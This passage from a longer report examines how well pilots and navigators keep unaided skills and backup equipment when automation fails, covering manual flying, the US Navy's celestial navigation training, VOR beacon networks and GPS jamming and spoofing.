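The Inspector General sounded more satisfied three years later. In *Perspectives on Overseeing the Safety of the U.S. Air Transportation System*, Scovel (2019) told a Senate subcommittee that the FAA had "taken steps" to emphasise manual flying and monitoring, as his office had recommended. He listed the new simulator manoeuvres but mentioned no metrics for monitoring or standard for sufficient practice, and he did not say whether his office had formally closed the recommendations. He also repeated the 90 percent estimate without citing new data.

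In January 2022, nearly five years after the second alert, the FAA was still trying to find out how airlines had responded to it. Officials wrote in a request for approval, *Survey of Industry's Response to Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) 17007*, that airlines don't share their policies publicly and that the agency had found no other source for the information. The officials also expected pilots to have fewer chances to practise in future.

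In its questionnaire, the FAA asked operations managers whether their policies covered four of the alert's recommendations and what data they had used to judge any changes. It did not ask how often pilots flew by hand or whether the airline set a quota. Even a complete set of answers would therefore have given the FAA more information about airlines' policies than about how their pilots flew.

#### How much pilots fly by hand

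Flight data from three large airlines give a more direct measurement. According to RASG-PA, manual flight averaged less than five minutes of total flight time. If that average is per flight and two pilots split the manual flying equally, each gets less than two and a half minutes per flight. The advisory does not name the airlines or specify whether flying with the autothrottle on counted as manual.

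This makes the 90 percent estimate look too low. On a two-hour flight, 10 percent would be 12 minutes of hand flying, more than twice the measured average. But the three airlines may not be typical, and individual pilots could differ widely from the average.

IATA asked pilots on what share of their approaches they switched off each system. The table shows how many answered "0 percent".

| Systems off | Pilots who answered | Pilots who answered "0 percent" |
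|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 3,276 | 614 (19 percent) |
| Autopilot and autothrottle | 3,155 | 1,375 (44 percent) |
| Autopilot, autothrottle and flight director | 3,113 | 1,650 (53 percent) |

The question did not specify how early in the approach the systems had to be off. Another 526 pilots answered "100 percent" for the autopilot, and many may have meant that they disconnect it shortly before landing. The difference between the rows is more informative than any single figure. Many pilots steer by hand on at least some approaches, but more than half said they never do so without the flight director and autothrottle. Those pilots do not get the kind of practice that Casner and colleagues recommended.

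Pilots fly by hand even less often in cruise. Only 168 of 3,778 pilots reported recent experience of hand flying at high altitude, where the crew of Air France 447 had to take over from the autopilot.

The survey can't show whether the FAA's encouragement changed anything. IATA ran it once, so there are no earlier results to compare, and only 4 percent of the pilots who gave a region were based in North America. More than a quarter were in the Middle East and North Africa, where policies were strictest, so the worldwide percentages depend heavily on who replied. To judge the effect of the two alerts, the FAA would have needed US airlines' flight data from before and after 2013.

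### Measuring practice and measuring ability

Even good data on how often pilots fly by hand would not show how well they can do it. Most of the pilots in Gillen's study said they regularly flew by hand, yet they did poorly when tested with only basic instruments, which was a harder task than the one they had practised.

Practice seems to help, but in Ebbatson's study it accounted for only a small part of the differences between pilots, so two pilots who met the same quota could differ greatly in ability. An airline can use a quota to confirm that pilots have practiced, but it still needs a test to find out whether they are good enough.

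Flight data can serve both purposes to some extent. They can show how long a pilot flew by hand, which systems were off and how far the aircraft strayed. But a false airspeed reading almost never happens on an ordinary flight, so an airline has to use the simulator to test how the same pilot would cope with one, preferably when the pilot doesn't expect it.

Halldale reports that 30 percent of the training managers and chief pilots in a 2025 survey admitted to limited knowledge of their pilots' manual flying proficiency. The survey covered only 22 or 23 airlines (the article gives both numbers), so 30 percent is about seven airlines. All the European airlines said they knew how proficient their pilots were. Sunjoo Advani, who presented the results, questioned some of these answers because the airlines' safety departments were monitoring the pilots, and he thought this might be a job for the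 training department.

The managers disagreed about whether to make some practice on passenger flights mandatory. Advani was wary, saying that "mandatory does not always lead to a better solution". Airlines could settle part of this disagreement by trying different minimums. An airline could assign some pilots to fly a raw-data approach every month and others every three months, then give both groups the same unexpected failures in the simulator. If the first group did clearly better, the airline would have the kind of evidence that the FAA's committee said was missing in 2016.

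## Celestial navigation as a backup to GPS

The US Navy sets a quota for practising celestial navigation, a kind of rule the FAA advises airlines to avoid. Since 2015, the Navy's navigation manual has required every ship to complete a "day's work" in celestial navigation daily, although GPS is nearly always available. More than half of the people training as ships' navigators say they have never done one. The Navy adopted the rule after dropping the skill from its training for several years, so its experience is a test of whether an organisation can bring back an unaided skill it has let lapse.

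### How a sight becomes a position

The simplest sight is of the sun at noon, when it is at its highest and lies due north or due south of the ship. The navigator measures the sun's altitude, meaning its angle above the horizon, and looks up its declination, the latitude of the spot directly beneath it. These two angles give the ship's latitude.

Suppose the altitude is 62°15′, the declination is 10°30′ N and the ship is north of the sun. The symbol ′ stands for an arcminute, which is a sixtieth of a degree.

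1. A sun directly overhead would have an altitude of 90°. This one is lower by 90° − 62°15′ = 27°45′.
2. The ship is therefore 27°45′ of latitude from the spot beneath the sun. This works because the sun is so far away that its rays reach both places almost parallel.
3. The ship is to the north, so its latitude is 10°30′ + 27°45′ = 38°15′ N.

If the ship were south of the sun, the navigator would subtract instead and get 17°15′ S.

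A navigator who misread the altitude as 62°14′ would get a latitude of 38°16′ N, one arcminute too far north. The Earth is about 40,000 kilometres around and a full circle contains 21,600 arcminutes, so each arcminute of error in the altitude shifts the calculated position by about 1.85 kilometres, or one nautical mile.

The navigator gets the figure of 62°15′ by correcting the sextant reading. From a bridge 25 metres above the sea, the visible horizon lies almost nine arcminutes below the true horizontal, so the navigator subtracts that amount. Navigators usually measure to the sun's lower edge, so they add about 16 arcminutes to reach its centre. They also subtract a little for the bending of light in the atmosphere. Forgetting the correction for the height of the bridge would put the navigator wrong by nearly nine miles, far more than an unsteady hand would. Pilots in the retention experiments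 forgot procedures faster than they lost the ability to control the aircraft. If navigators are similar, they will forget these corrections before they forget how to hold a sextant.

A noon sight doesn't need an exact clock, because the navigator can watch the sun until it stops climbing. But the sight gives only latitude. For a full position, the navigator needs sights in other directions, timed to the second. Cadets on a Pacific training voyage with Cal Poly, a California university, work in pairs, one taking the sight and the other recording the time.

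To use one of these sights, the navigator first calculates what altitude the star would have if the ship were exactly at its dead-reckoning position:

sin *h* = sin *φ* sin *δ* + cos *φ* cos *δ* cos *t*

Here *h* is the altitude, *φ* the latitude of the dead-reckoning position, *δ* the star's declination and *t* the difference in longitude between the ship and the spot beneath the star. If the calculation gives 41°20′ but the sextant gives 41°15′, the ship is five miles farther from the star than the navigator thought. The navigator measures five miles on the chart, directly away from the star, and draws a line there at right angles to the star's direction. The ship is somewhere on that line. A second star gives another line, and the ship is where the two cross.

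By day, often only the sun is visible. The navigator can draw a line from a morning sight, move it along the chart by the distance the ship has since sailed, and cross it with a line from a later sight. The resulting position, called a running fix, includes any error in the estimated course or speed. Navigators usually take star sights at dawn and dusk, when both the stars and the horizon are visible.

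Celestial navigation can replace GPS for only part of a voyage. An instructor says in AP's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* that a skilled navigator may get within 1.5 miles of the ship's true position, whereas GPS is accurate to within feet. An error of 1.5 miles is usually acceptable in the open ocean but far too large for entering a harbour, where a crew without GPS would have to rely on landmarks and radar.

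### The Navy's withdrawal and return

Sources give either 1998 or 2006 as the year the US Naval Academy, which trains naval officers at Annapolis, stopped teaching celestial navigation, but they are describing different decisions. The Academy cut its required course in 1998 but continued some lessons for a few years, according to AP. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson 2015), the Academy's announcement that the subject was returning, gives 2006 as the year the Academy removed it. A Navy spokeswoman told AP that the fleet also ended all its celestial navigation training in 2006.

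| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1998 | The Academy cuts its required course |
| 2000 | The Navy's training programme for officers at civilian universities stops teaching the subject |
| 2006 | The Academy drops what remained, and the Navy ends training across the fleet |
| 2011 | Training resumes for ships' navigators and assistant navigators |
| 2015 | The Academy resumes teaching, with three hours of theory |
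| 2015 to 2017 | Training resumes for enlisted quartermasters, the sailors who help navigate a ship |

The date when celestial navigation training returned for enlisted sailors is the least certain. Officials said in 2015 that they were still developing the course and expected it to be ready in 2016. *Written in the Stars*, from the US military's news service DVIDS, gives 2015 as the year the subject returned to the quartermasters' school. Other sources give 2017 for the return of basic lessons for junior officers and quartermasters, but they cite an article published in February 2016, which can only have described a plan.

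The Naval Academy cut the course in 1998, after a curriculum review that had begun two years earlier, partly in response to a cheating scandal. The reviewers considered the course outdated, and the superintendent consulted the commanders of Navy ships before cutting it and adding lessons on computer navigation. Students were relieved, because they could have to enter 20 figures for a single star. The course must have looked like a poor use of their time, since GPS was by then accurate, reliable and much easier to use. But crews need a backup only when the main system fails, so how often they use it is a poor guide to its value.

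The Navy also removed celestial navigation from ship inspections, according to Naval Today's *USS Bonhomme Richard sailors navigate by the stars*. Some crews kept practicing it, including the USS Bonhomme Richard's, whose navigation department taught it to sailors on the job.

#### Why officials brought it back

Admiral Jonathan Greenert, the Chief of Naval Operations, ordered that celestial navigation be taught again, according to the shipping news site gCaptain. AP attributed the change to the growing threat of cyberattacks, and an Academy instructor told its reporter that computers were great but "there's no backup".

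The Academy's announcement was more cautious about the threat, with Arneson writing that cyberattacks were not the most likely reason for electronic navigation to fail and mentioning ageing systems, electrical failures and satellite malfunctions. The cause affects how much unaided skill a crew needs. A navigator can still use a computer to work out sights if an enemy jams GPS, but may have to do the calculations by hand if the ship loses electrical power.

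Brumfiel (2016) reported for NPR that at least one Navy ship had run aground in the previous decade partly because of problems with its electronic navigation system. This was a good reason to distrust electronic navigation but a weaker reason to teach sextant use, because ships run aground in shallow water, usually near land, where an error of a mile or two can be fatal and other methods of checking a position are more accurate.

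#### Who still knew how to teach it

An organisation that stops teaching a skill eventually loses its teachers too. Terry Carraway, a retired Navy captain, set up a foundation in the early 1980s to keep experienced celestial navigators in touch in case the country needed them as instructors. The foundation once had more than 500 members, but it disbanded in 2002 because, he told AP, "the old celestial navigators all passed away".

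The Navy could still get help from civilians at the US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for merchant ships and had never stopped teaching celestial navigation. One of its instructors shared materials with the Naval Academy, which had also kept its sextants. The gap in training lasted only from 2006 to 2011, so many serving officers had learned the skill before it began. Training would have been harder to restore if the gap had been longer or had included the merchant academies.

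### Three hours of theory

At first, the Academy restored only three hours of celestial navigation, as part of an advanced navigation course for third-year students. Arneson describes slide presentations, homework and tests. An Academy spokeswoman told the magazine Ocean Navigator that students learned the concepts but not how to use the sextant. In the 1990s, students had taken sights themselves and worked out the results in tests.

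Some students got more than this. Arneson writes that nearly 600 took part in summer cruises on the Academy's training vessels, which gave them a practical understanding of the benefits of celestial navigation and of what a day's work involves. That understanding doesn't necessarily mean they could do the work themselves. Those who joined the offshore sailing team used celestial navigation in a race to Bermuda.

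The Navy gave much more training to the people who would navigate its ships. According to Ocean Navigator, officers at the Navy's Surface Warfare School in Newport, Rhode Island, spent 26 hours on theory and sextant practice, including star fixes and noon sights. Training the people responsible for the backup more thoroughly than everyone else is sensible, but the Academy's three hours would leave most new officers unable to take over from a ship's navigator or spot the navigator's mistakes.

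### Being taught, being able and being in practice

A navigator who was taught celestial navigation may never have been able to do it, or may now be out of practice. AP describes an officer who studied the stars for two weeks in 2004, then served as a navigator on a cruiser and never needed a sextant. His training record would have looked the same whether or not he had kept up the skill.

A record of courses shows only that a navigator was taught. To test the navigator's ability, an examiner has to compare their results with a known position. A log of recent sights shows whether the navigator is in practice, which is what the Navy's daily requirement addresses.

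In a traditional day's work, the navigator takes star sights before sunrise and at dusk, takes sun sights in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon, and keeps a dead-reckoning plot throughout. *Ships must practice celestial navigation* (O'Donnell and Chlaupek, 2025), an article in the naval magazine *Proceedings*, reports that the Navy has required every ship to do this daily since 2015. Walter O'Donnell, who teaches the Navy's course for ships' navigators and their assistants, has asked more than 1,000 students whether they had ever done a day's work, and fewer than half said yes.

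This was an instructor's informal question, so it can't show what share of ships comply. Some students may have had little time at sea since 2015, and others may have served on ships where a colleague did the work. However, the question set a very low bar, since a ship that followed the rule for 100 days at sea would complete the day's work 100 times. These students were also about to take charge of navigation or assist the person who did. They had some reason to give their instructor the answer he wanted, which would make the true share even lower.

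Most of the students admitted that celestial navigation was the first part of the job they dropped when administrative work piled up. Navigators also run departments, stand watches and prepare for inspections. Their captain will notice a late report, but may not notice a skipped star sight while GPS is working.

Practicing celestial navigation adds almost no risk to a Navy ship's voyage, because the ship can keep steering by GPS while its navigator takes sights. Added risk is a stronger argument against quotas for manual flying on passenger flights. The Navy's difficulty is that the practice takes time, and apparently many ships neglected it for that reason when no one was checking.

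Some crews do comply. DVIDS describes daily celestial navigation practice on the aircraft carrier USS Eisenhower, led by a navigator who first used the skill at sea in 1999, before the Navy dropped it.

O'Donnell and Chlaupek suggest that navigators give the captain the previous day's checklist with their noon reports, and that captains relieve navigators of other watches where possible. The first suggestion would make missed days visible, and the second would free some of the time needed for practice. The checklist might not reveal poor work, but the ship also has a GPS position for the moment of each sight, so the captain could ask how far the navigator's result was from it. This would make daily practice a regular test of ability with very little extra work. Airlines can't do this as easily for manual flying, since there is no single correct answer to compare a pilot's decisions with.

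### The voyage of USS Essex

In February 2022, the crew of USS Essex, an amphibious assault ship carrying about 3,000 people, sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to San Diego by celestial navigation. The bridge team did not use GPS, the electronic chart system or the Navy's software for working out sights. O'Donnell was on board as an adviser, and his co-author, then Lieutenant Commander Caroline Stanton, was the ship's navigator. They describe a five-day voyage, while DVIDS's *Stars Guide Essex Home* (2022) says it took six days.

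The crew had prepared for months. Stanton had trained them in the theory and the use of the sextant. On two earlier ocean crossings, she had them keep celestial plots and compare the results with GPS. During the voyage, two teams on the bridge kept separate plots on paper.

Sailors in the ship's combat information centre, a control room away from the bridge, kept tracking the ship's position by GPS, with orders to say nothing unless it strayed 10 miles from its planned track. That left plenty of room for mistakes in the open Pacific. An airline crew practising manual flight has no comparable margin, because a large error in speed or height can become dangerous within seconds.

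On the first day, the ship ended up five miles off track. For the rest of the voyage it stayed within two miles, and near San Diego the crew consistently plotted it within one mile. The first day may have been the worst because the crew had previously practised with the answer available. A single voyage can't establish this, as currents and weather also changed.

These distances measure how well the ship kept to its route, not the errors in its estimated positions. A navigator can know exactly where the ship is even after a current has pushed it five miles off its route. To stay close to the route, the crew had to determine the ship's position and predict how the sea would move it before the next fix.

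The ship usually went 12 hours overnight without a fix, and twice cloud extended the gap to more than 15 hours. At 16 knots a ship covers 192 miles in 12 hours, so a one-degree course error puts it about 3.4 miles off track. To stay within two miles over that distance, the crew had to keep the combined effect of steering errors and unexpected currents below about 0.6 degrees.

After an evening fix, the navigators worked out how far wind and current had moved the ship since the last one. They then made a small course correction, and couldn't tell whether it had worked until the stars reappeared at dawn. Officers who are used to electronic charts see the result of a correction almost at once. O'Donnell and Chlaupek found the waiting "gut-wrenching", which suggests that classroom exercises in calculation leave out a hard part of the task.

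The junior officers and quartermasters enjoyed the voyage. They could no longer make constant tiny corrections to keep the ship exactly on the line on the screen, and according to the paper, this saved fuel.

#### How strong the evidence is

The voyage proved that a modern warship can cross a large stretch of ocean without electronic navigation, but it is much weaker evidence about what an ordinary crew could do if GPS failed without warning. Essex had an enthusiastic navigator, one of the Navy's leading instructors, months of preparation and a known starting time. The two experts were on or near the bridge for about 18 hours a day, and working out sights by hand took three to four of those hours. A navigator working alone, with the usual administrative duties, could not keep this up for long.

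The crew may also have been less isolated from GPS than the Navy's account suggests. DVIDS reports that nobody shared the logged position with the navigation team or the bridge watch. But according to O'Donnell and Chlaupek, the quartermaster of the watch, who kept one of the two celestial plots, also recorded the ship's position from an electronic display in the chart room. Stanton told the quartermasters to look only at the coordinates and to keep the chart view offset, but a quartermaster could still have compared the coordinates with the paper plot. Neither account suggests that anyone did, but a stricter trial would have had someone else record the electronic position.

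In June 2023, the destroyer USS Porter made a similar crossing of the Atlantic after its navigator and senior quartermaster expressed interest. Crews that volunteer are likely to be better than average. To learn what most ships can do, the Navy would have to choose ships at random and tell their crews shortly before departure. It could keep the same 10-mile safety limit.

O'Donnell and Chlaupek recommend that ships make such a voyage whenever they cross the Atlantic or Pacific. They suggest that crews start by using the sextant once a day, then enter celestial positions into a laptop disconnected from GPS, and only later work entirely on paper.

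### The Navy's training in 2026

The Navy has since lengthened its Surface Navigator course from five weeks in 2025 to seven in 2026, according to the Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet*. Students measure the sun's height at noon from the school's roof and visit a planetarium to learn the constellations. They learn to navigate without electronics before they learn the electronic chart system.

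O'Donnell, who supervises the course, says this order helps students understand what the electronic system is doing and notice when a position "doesn't look right". If he is correct, the training is useful even on ships that never lose GPS. A navigator who expects the ship to be 20 miles farther south has a reason to question a plausible but false position. Casner and colleagues hoped pilots might get a similar benefit from following the automation closely, and testing for it is just as important here.

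The department reports that the new course led to a 17 percent increase in graduation and pass rates among enlisted students. Some improvement is unsurprising because the course is 40 percent longer. Passing a course on land also doesn't show how well someone navigates a year later. O'Donnell also says graduates boast of sailing 3,000 miles without GPS, which suggests that other ships have followed Essex's example but doesn't show how many.

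The commander of the Navy's surface forces has also ordered all ships to practise celestial navigation on open-ocean transits. As the Department of War describes it, the order doesn't specify how often crews must practise or how accurate they must be. A ship could comply by taking one noon sight in a week-long crossing, much less than the daily work the navigation manual already required. The order may still have more effect if captains expect to be asked about it.

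### Coast Guard cutters

The US Coast Guard requires proficiency in celestial navigation but not daily practice. Its *Coast Guard Navigation Standards Manual* (2020, amended November 2021) applies the requirement to icebreakers, larger cutters, the training ship Eagle and seagoing buoy tenders in two districts. Smaller cutters and boats, which mostly stay near the coast, are exempt.

The manual defines proficiency by six tasks. A crew must be able to:

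- determine the times of sunrise, sunset, moonrise, moonset and local noon
- measure the error of the gyrocompass, using the sun or another celestial body
- get a line of position from the sun
- find latitude from a noon sight
- combine sights into a fix
- find latitude and compass error from Polaris, the Pole Star.

This list is much clearer than a general instruction to stay proficient, but it sets no tolerance for any task, so a fix that is 10 miles out still counts. The manual also sets no interval for practice. Crews must take "opportunities" to practise when weather and operations permit, so they can put it off, just as pilots can when they are told to fly by hand in suitable conditions.

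An article from the U.S. Naval Institute, written soon after the Naval Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation, said that most Coast Guard sextants got more attention during annual property inventories than from watch officers. This is one writer's impression of practice under an earlier version of the policy. But the current wording would do little to prevent the same neglect, because a captain can always find more urgent work than taking star sights.

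A backup skill is more likely to survive if people have an ordinary reason to use part of it, so the compass tasks may outlast the others. Even when GPS works, a crew still needs to check its compass, which it can do by calculating the sun's true direction and comparing it with the compass reading. This keeps the crew familiar with the almanac and the calculations, though not with measuring altitudes.

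### What merchant officers must show

The code of the International Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers (STCW) requires deck officers on merchant ships to have the "ability to use celestial bodies to determine the ship's position". Unlike the Navy's daily requirement, this is a standard of competence, and each country decides how to assess it.

The Massachusetts Maritime Academy publishes an assessment that the US authorities use for part of this competence. An assessor gives the candidate three observations of the sun, with the times, directions and calculated distances needed to draw a line from each. The candidate moves the lines to a common time and finds where they meet, which must be within two nautical miles of the assessor's solution. Candidates may use an electronic almanac and calculation software. Those whose certificates limit them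 to near-coastal waters don't need to take the assessment.

The two-mile tolerance allows only for errors in processing and plotting, because the candidate in this assessment doesn't take the sights. It therefore isn't directly comparable with the 1.5 miles that a skilled navigator may achieve at sea. If a candidate whose plot was 1.5 miles from the assessor's made the same error when working from real sights that were 1.5 miles out, the total error could reach three miles if both errors lay in the same direction.

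The assessment is also only one part of an officer's training. At Maine Maritime Academy, students take sights and work out positions on summer training cruises, according to Ocean Navigator. Meeting the two-mile standard would not by itself show an employer that an officer can find a star through broken cloud from a moving deck.

#### Whether software makes the skill aided

A navigator who measures a celestial body's altitude with a sextant and lets a computer do the calculation is like a pilot who moves the controls while following the flight director. The navigator's method does not depend on satellites, so it works as a backup if only GPS fails, but not if the ship loses its computers as well.

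Software also removes many opportunities for error. O'Donnell and Chlaupek, who calculated everything by hand on Essex, tell navigators attempting a similar voyage that they may use the Navy's program instead. They regard the full paper method as the highest level of skill, and believe that any graduate of the navigator course can manage with the program and paper charts. Requiring everyone to calculate by hand would take far more training time and protect against a less common combination of failures.

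Britain's review of training for deck cadets reached a similar compromise. The Cadet Training & Modernisation Working Group (2023), in *07. Deck*, recommended keeping the sextant because sights are still a secondary means of checking a ship's position on ocean voyages. It proposed teaching mainly with software and keeping manual calculation as a backup. It also suggested that cadets review and practise their sextant skills at sea. Cadets taught this way would need some practice without the software, or they could end up having seen the manual method only in class.

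#### The revision of the international standard

The IMO is revising the whole STCW convention and may change how much celestial navigation it requires officers to learn. IMO's *Comprehensive review of the STCW Convention and Code* describes more than 400 gaps that member states identified by February 2025, and cites advances in digital technology and automation among the reasons for the review. In February 2026, an IMO subcommittee discussed how much celestial navigation training is still needed, according to DNV's *IMO Sub-Committee on Human Element, Training and Watchkeeping (HTW 12)*.

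A working group then considered 154 proposals on the training of deck and engine officers. The Nautical Institute's *IMO STCW Review* (2026) lists the main provisional outcomes, which include cyber security awareness but no change to celestial navigation. Member states also want to let simulator training replace up to three months of the sea time required of new officers. A simulator can show a cadet more kinds of weather and failure than three months at sea might. But it would have to reproduce a moving deck and a hazy horizon to replace the experience of taking sights at sea.

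None of this is final, and the Nautical Institute expects the IMO to consider the complete package in summer 2030 and adopt it late that year. Until then, merchant officers on ocean-going ships must still learn to find their position from the sun and stars.

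## Equipment that unaided navigation depends on

An officer who can find a ship's position from the sun still needs a sextant, an almanac and an accurate clock. A pilot who remembers how to follow radio beacons still needs a working beacon within range, a receiver and an airport where the aircraft can land without GPS. This equipment costs money and crews seldom use it, so it is an obvious target for budget cuts. The FAA has set a minimum for how much of it to keep, which is a reliance threshold that applies to infrastructure rather than to people's skills.

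### The minimum network of radio beacons

The FAA began moving aircraft from VOR beacons to satellite navigation in 2006, according to its *Backup Navigation During a GPS disruption* (2025). Keeping both systems indefinitely would have been too expensive, but closing every beacon would have left many aircraft without a backup. In *Provision of Navigation Services for the Next Generation Air Transportation System* (2016), the agency settled on keeping a "minimum operational network" of the fewest beacons that would meet its criteria.

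The FAA's *Very High Frequency Omnidirectional Range Minimum Operational Network (VOR MON)* gives the two main criteria. An aircraft that loses GPS should be within 100 nautical miles of an airport where it can land without GPS, distance-measuring equipment or radar. It should also be able to receive a VOR signal at 5,000 feet or more above the ground. To achieve this with fewer beacons, the FAA approved longer ranges for those it kept. At 5,000 feet above a typical low-altitude beacon, the approved range grew from 40 to 70 nautical miles, roughly tripling the area the beacon covers.

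The network covers only the contiguous United States, and its criteria are looser in the western mountains. Pilots in some rural western areas may have to fly farther than 100 miles, according to *NextGen won't eliminate VOR navigation altogether*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA).

The FAA started with 896 beacons and planned to keep 590 (FAA, *VOR MON Program Status*, 2023). It had shut down 215 by April 2026, which would leave 681 (Lawrence, *FAA Navigation Programs Update*, 2026). The closures were due to end that July because of limited funds and other priorities, so the FAA expects to keep more beacons than it planned, some of them to fill holes in coverage.

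Most of these beacons are more than 30 years old, and the FAA has no contract to buy replacements. Lawrence lists taking parts from some beacons to repair others as one option. According to the FAA's *Distribution of known areas of low-altitude VOR gaps in coverage* (2026), a proposal to the agency's charting group, many beacons are out of service and flight checks have exposed limits in their coverage. The remaining gaps are too complicated for every pilot to work out. The proposal recommends shading them on charts, which would help pilots plan but wouldn't restore the signal.

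The FAA's standard for beacons is much easier to check than its advice to fly by hand "at least periodically", because an inspector can fly at 5,000 feet and test for a signal. But the standard covers only equipment on the ground. Private aircraft don't explicitly have to carry a VOR receiver, according to AOPA's *VOR Minimum Operational Network*. In 2016, the FAA called it prudent to stay proficient with VOR and did not require pilots to carry enough fuel to reach a backup airport.

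The missing fuel requirement could leave a pilot who lost GPS at the end of a trip unable to reach the airport that the network was meant to provide. A light aircraft flying at 120 knots takes 50 minutes to cover 100 nautical miles, but US rules for instrument flight generally require a reserve of only 45 minutes.

### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming drowns out satellite signals, while spoofing imitates them so that a receiver calculates a false position or time. According to IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), aircraft lost GPS signal 39.9 times per 1,000 flights in 2023, 56.1 times in 2024 and, provisionally, 57.1 times in 2025. The 2025 figure is about one loss for every 18 flights, although a single flight near a conflict zone may have several.

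Reports of interference have risen faster than recorded signal losses. Between 2023 and 2025, reports to IATA of jamming rose by 67 percent and of spoofing by 193 percent, while recorded signal losses per flight rose by 43 percent (IATA, 2026). Crews may have become more likely to report interference, so recorded losses are probably a better guide to the trend in jamming. They are less useful for spoofing, because a spoofed receiver may keep showing a position. IATA is still developing a way to identify spoofing in flight data.

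GPS interference also affects ships. The maritime analytics company Windward estimated that it disrupted nearly 1,000 ships a day in and around the Persian Gulf during the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025. In May 2025, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah in the Red Sea, and analysts suspected GPS jamming.

### What crews fell back on

On 9 November 2026, dozens of aircraft near Amsterdam's Schiphol airport lost GPS during about 20 minutes of jamming. *Dozens of planes lose GPS near Schiphol in jamming attack* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that seven had navigation problems while landing and that a KLM crew said both its GPS systems had failed. A data analyst traced the interference to the North Sea. A Dutch inspectorate is investigating, but there is no proof of who was responsible.

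The seven aircraft landed safely by following a controller's instructions, according to Dagblad010's *Gps-signaal van tientallen vliegtuigen bij Schiphol verstoord* (2026). A pilot who receives headings and altitudes from a controller doesn't need to navigate unaided, and can even let the autopilot fly them. This fallback depends instead on the controller's skill and on radar that works without GPS. Lawrence reports that the FAA is keeping its radars for GPS failures, since its newer tracking system relies on aircraft to broadcast positions they get from satellites.

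Controllers can get out of practice too. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from CANSO, the association of air traffic control providers, warns that controllers may need conventional navigation procedures they rarely use. They also have less time for each aircraft when many need help at once, so a controller who can guide seven aircraft through a short outage may not be able to guide 70.

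Interference around Dallas in 2022 had a larger effect on traffic. Pilots used ground-based navigation and radar guidance, but more than 230 departures were late, according to *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO attributes the disruption to spoofing. It also found that the FAA lacks the tools to detect interference as it happens and can investigate only after someone reports it.

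Interference can also disrupt a landing that isn't guided by GPS. CANSO describes an aircraft that was about to land in clear weather in April 2024 using an instrument landing system (ILS), which guides aircraft to the runway with radio beams. The aircraft's terrain warning system did depend on GPS, and it gave a false warning that CANSO attributes to satellite interference. In response, the crew climbed to 6,500 feet without telling the controller, although the published altitude for abandoning that approach was 2,000 feet. No other aircraft was above them.

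### Continuing the flight or landing safely

A fallback can maintain full service or only let people stop safely. CANSO notes that ICAO has not defined a minimum network and that states interpret the idea differently. Some want enough equipment for an aircraft to reach an airport and land, while others want navigation services to continue.

The FAA provides a fuller service for airliners than for many smaller aircraft. For airliners, it is expanding a network of distance-measuring equipment (DME). These ground stations reply to radio pulses from an aircraft, which times the replies to find its distance from each station. The flight management computer then combines several distances into a position. Lawrence reports that the FAA is adding about 123 stations so that suitably equipped aircraft can keep flying their usual kinds of route to and from the 62 busiest airports. The FAA expects to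 finish the coverage for cruising aircraft in 2027 and around airports in 2035.

Pilots need little extra skill to use this backup because one automatic system takes over from another. Aircraft without it have to rely on VOR beacons, a cheaper backup that depends more on unaided skill. Pilots of these aircraft can fly from beacon to beacon through the affected area or divert to a backup airport, but they may have to tune and identify each beacon by hand.

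The length of an outage also affects which fallback is adequate. A diversion may be acceptable if GPS fails for an afternoon, but airlines can't divert their flights every day for months. The *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026), from EASA and the air traffic coordinator EUROCONTROL, assumes that interference will continue for the foreseeable future. It aims to protect capacity as well as safety, so a fallback that only lets aircraft land safely would not be enough.

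### Charts, clocks and sextants

The IMO's main safety treaty requires ships to carry nautical charts. An approved electronic chart system can meet this requirement if the ship also has a backup, usually paper charts or a second electronic system. The IMO's performance standards require the backup to let the crew take over safely and complete the voyage, which matters because a ship in mid-ocean may be days from a harbour.

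A second electronic system protects against a broken screen or computer. But if both systems take their position from the same GPS receiver, an error in that receiver will put the same false position on both. An officer who notices the error can still use either system's chart to plot positions from radar and landmarks. Paper charts also work without electricity, so they suit a crew practising for a wider failure, such as the one on USS Essex.

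Out of sight of land, the officer also needs the equipment for celestial navigation. The treaty's list of navigational equipment doesn't include a sextant, although officers on ocean-going ships must learn to navigate with one. Individual countries can require sextants on their own ships, but where they don't, a trained officer may not have one on board.

If the ship's clock takes its time from GPS, spoofing could corrupt the sextant position as well as the GPS position. The ship therefore needs a clock that keeps time independently of GPS. It also needs an almanac for the current year.

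### Unpractised pilots and missing beacons

A backup can fail even when the equipment works, if people have forgotten how to use it. None of the 16 pilots in the 747 study practised navigating by beacon. To fly on instruments, US pilots must have practised tracking courses within the past six months, but this rule doesn't prevent the problem because they can use GPS for that practice.

Even a well-practised pilot can arrive in an area where the beacon is out of service. To find out whether the backup would work, a regulator has to test pilots and equipment together, for example by asking crews to fly a route using only the beacons transmitting that day. A simulator could reproduce the same outages without affecting passengers.

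GPS interference can also weaken the backup. CANSO warns that jamming or spoofing can stop the flight management computer from tuning beacons properly, so pilots may have to tune them by hand, which they rarely do. EASA and EUROCONTROL report that very severe interference has disrupted the flights that calibrate ground beacons.

### What states are asked to keep

IATA wants states to keep essential conventional equipment fully operational, especially instrument landing systems (ILS). ICAO, the IMO and the UN's telecommunications agency likewise asked states in a joint statement to maintain conventional navigation infrastructure for emergencies. European countries went further in a paper for ICAO (2025) and proposed that states maintain a minimum network for navigation and surveillance that doesn't depend on satellites.

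These are requests, and ICAO can't force states to stop the interference either. Its 2025 assembly condemned interference from Russia, but ICAO has no policing powers, according to The Star's *UN aviation assembly closes with rebuke of Russia over satellite navigation jamming* (2025).

Binding European law currently requires a move by 6 June 2030 to procedures that rely mainly on satellites, and it will restrict conventional ones, including basic ILS approaches. IATA (2024) reported that France was considering removing basic ILS equipment from secondary airports. EASA plans to revise the EU rule before the restrictions cause problems. The restrictions would also affect pilots' skills, because pilots couldn't practise conventional approaches on ordinary flights if they were allowed to use them only in an emergency.

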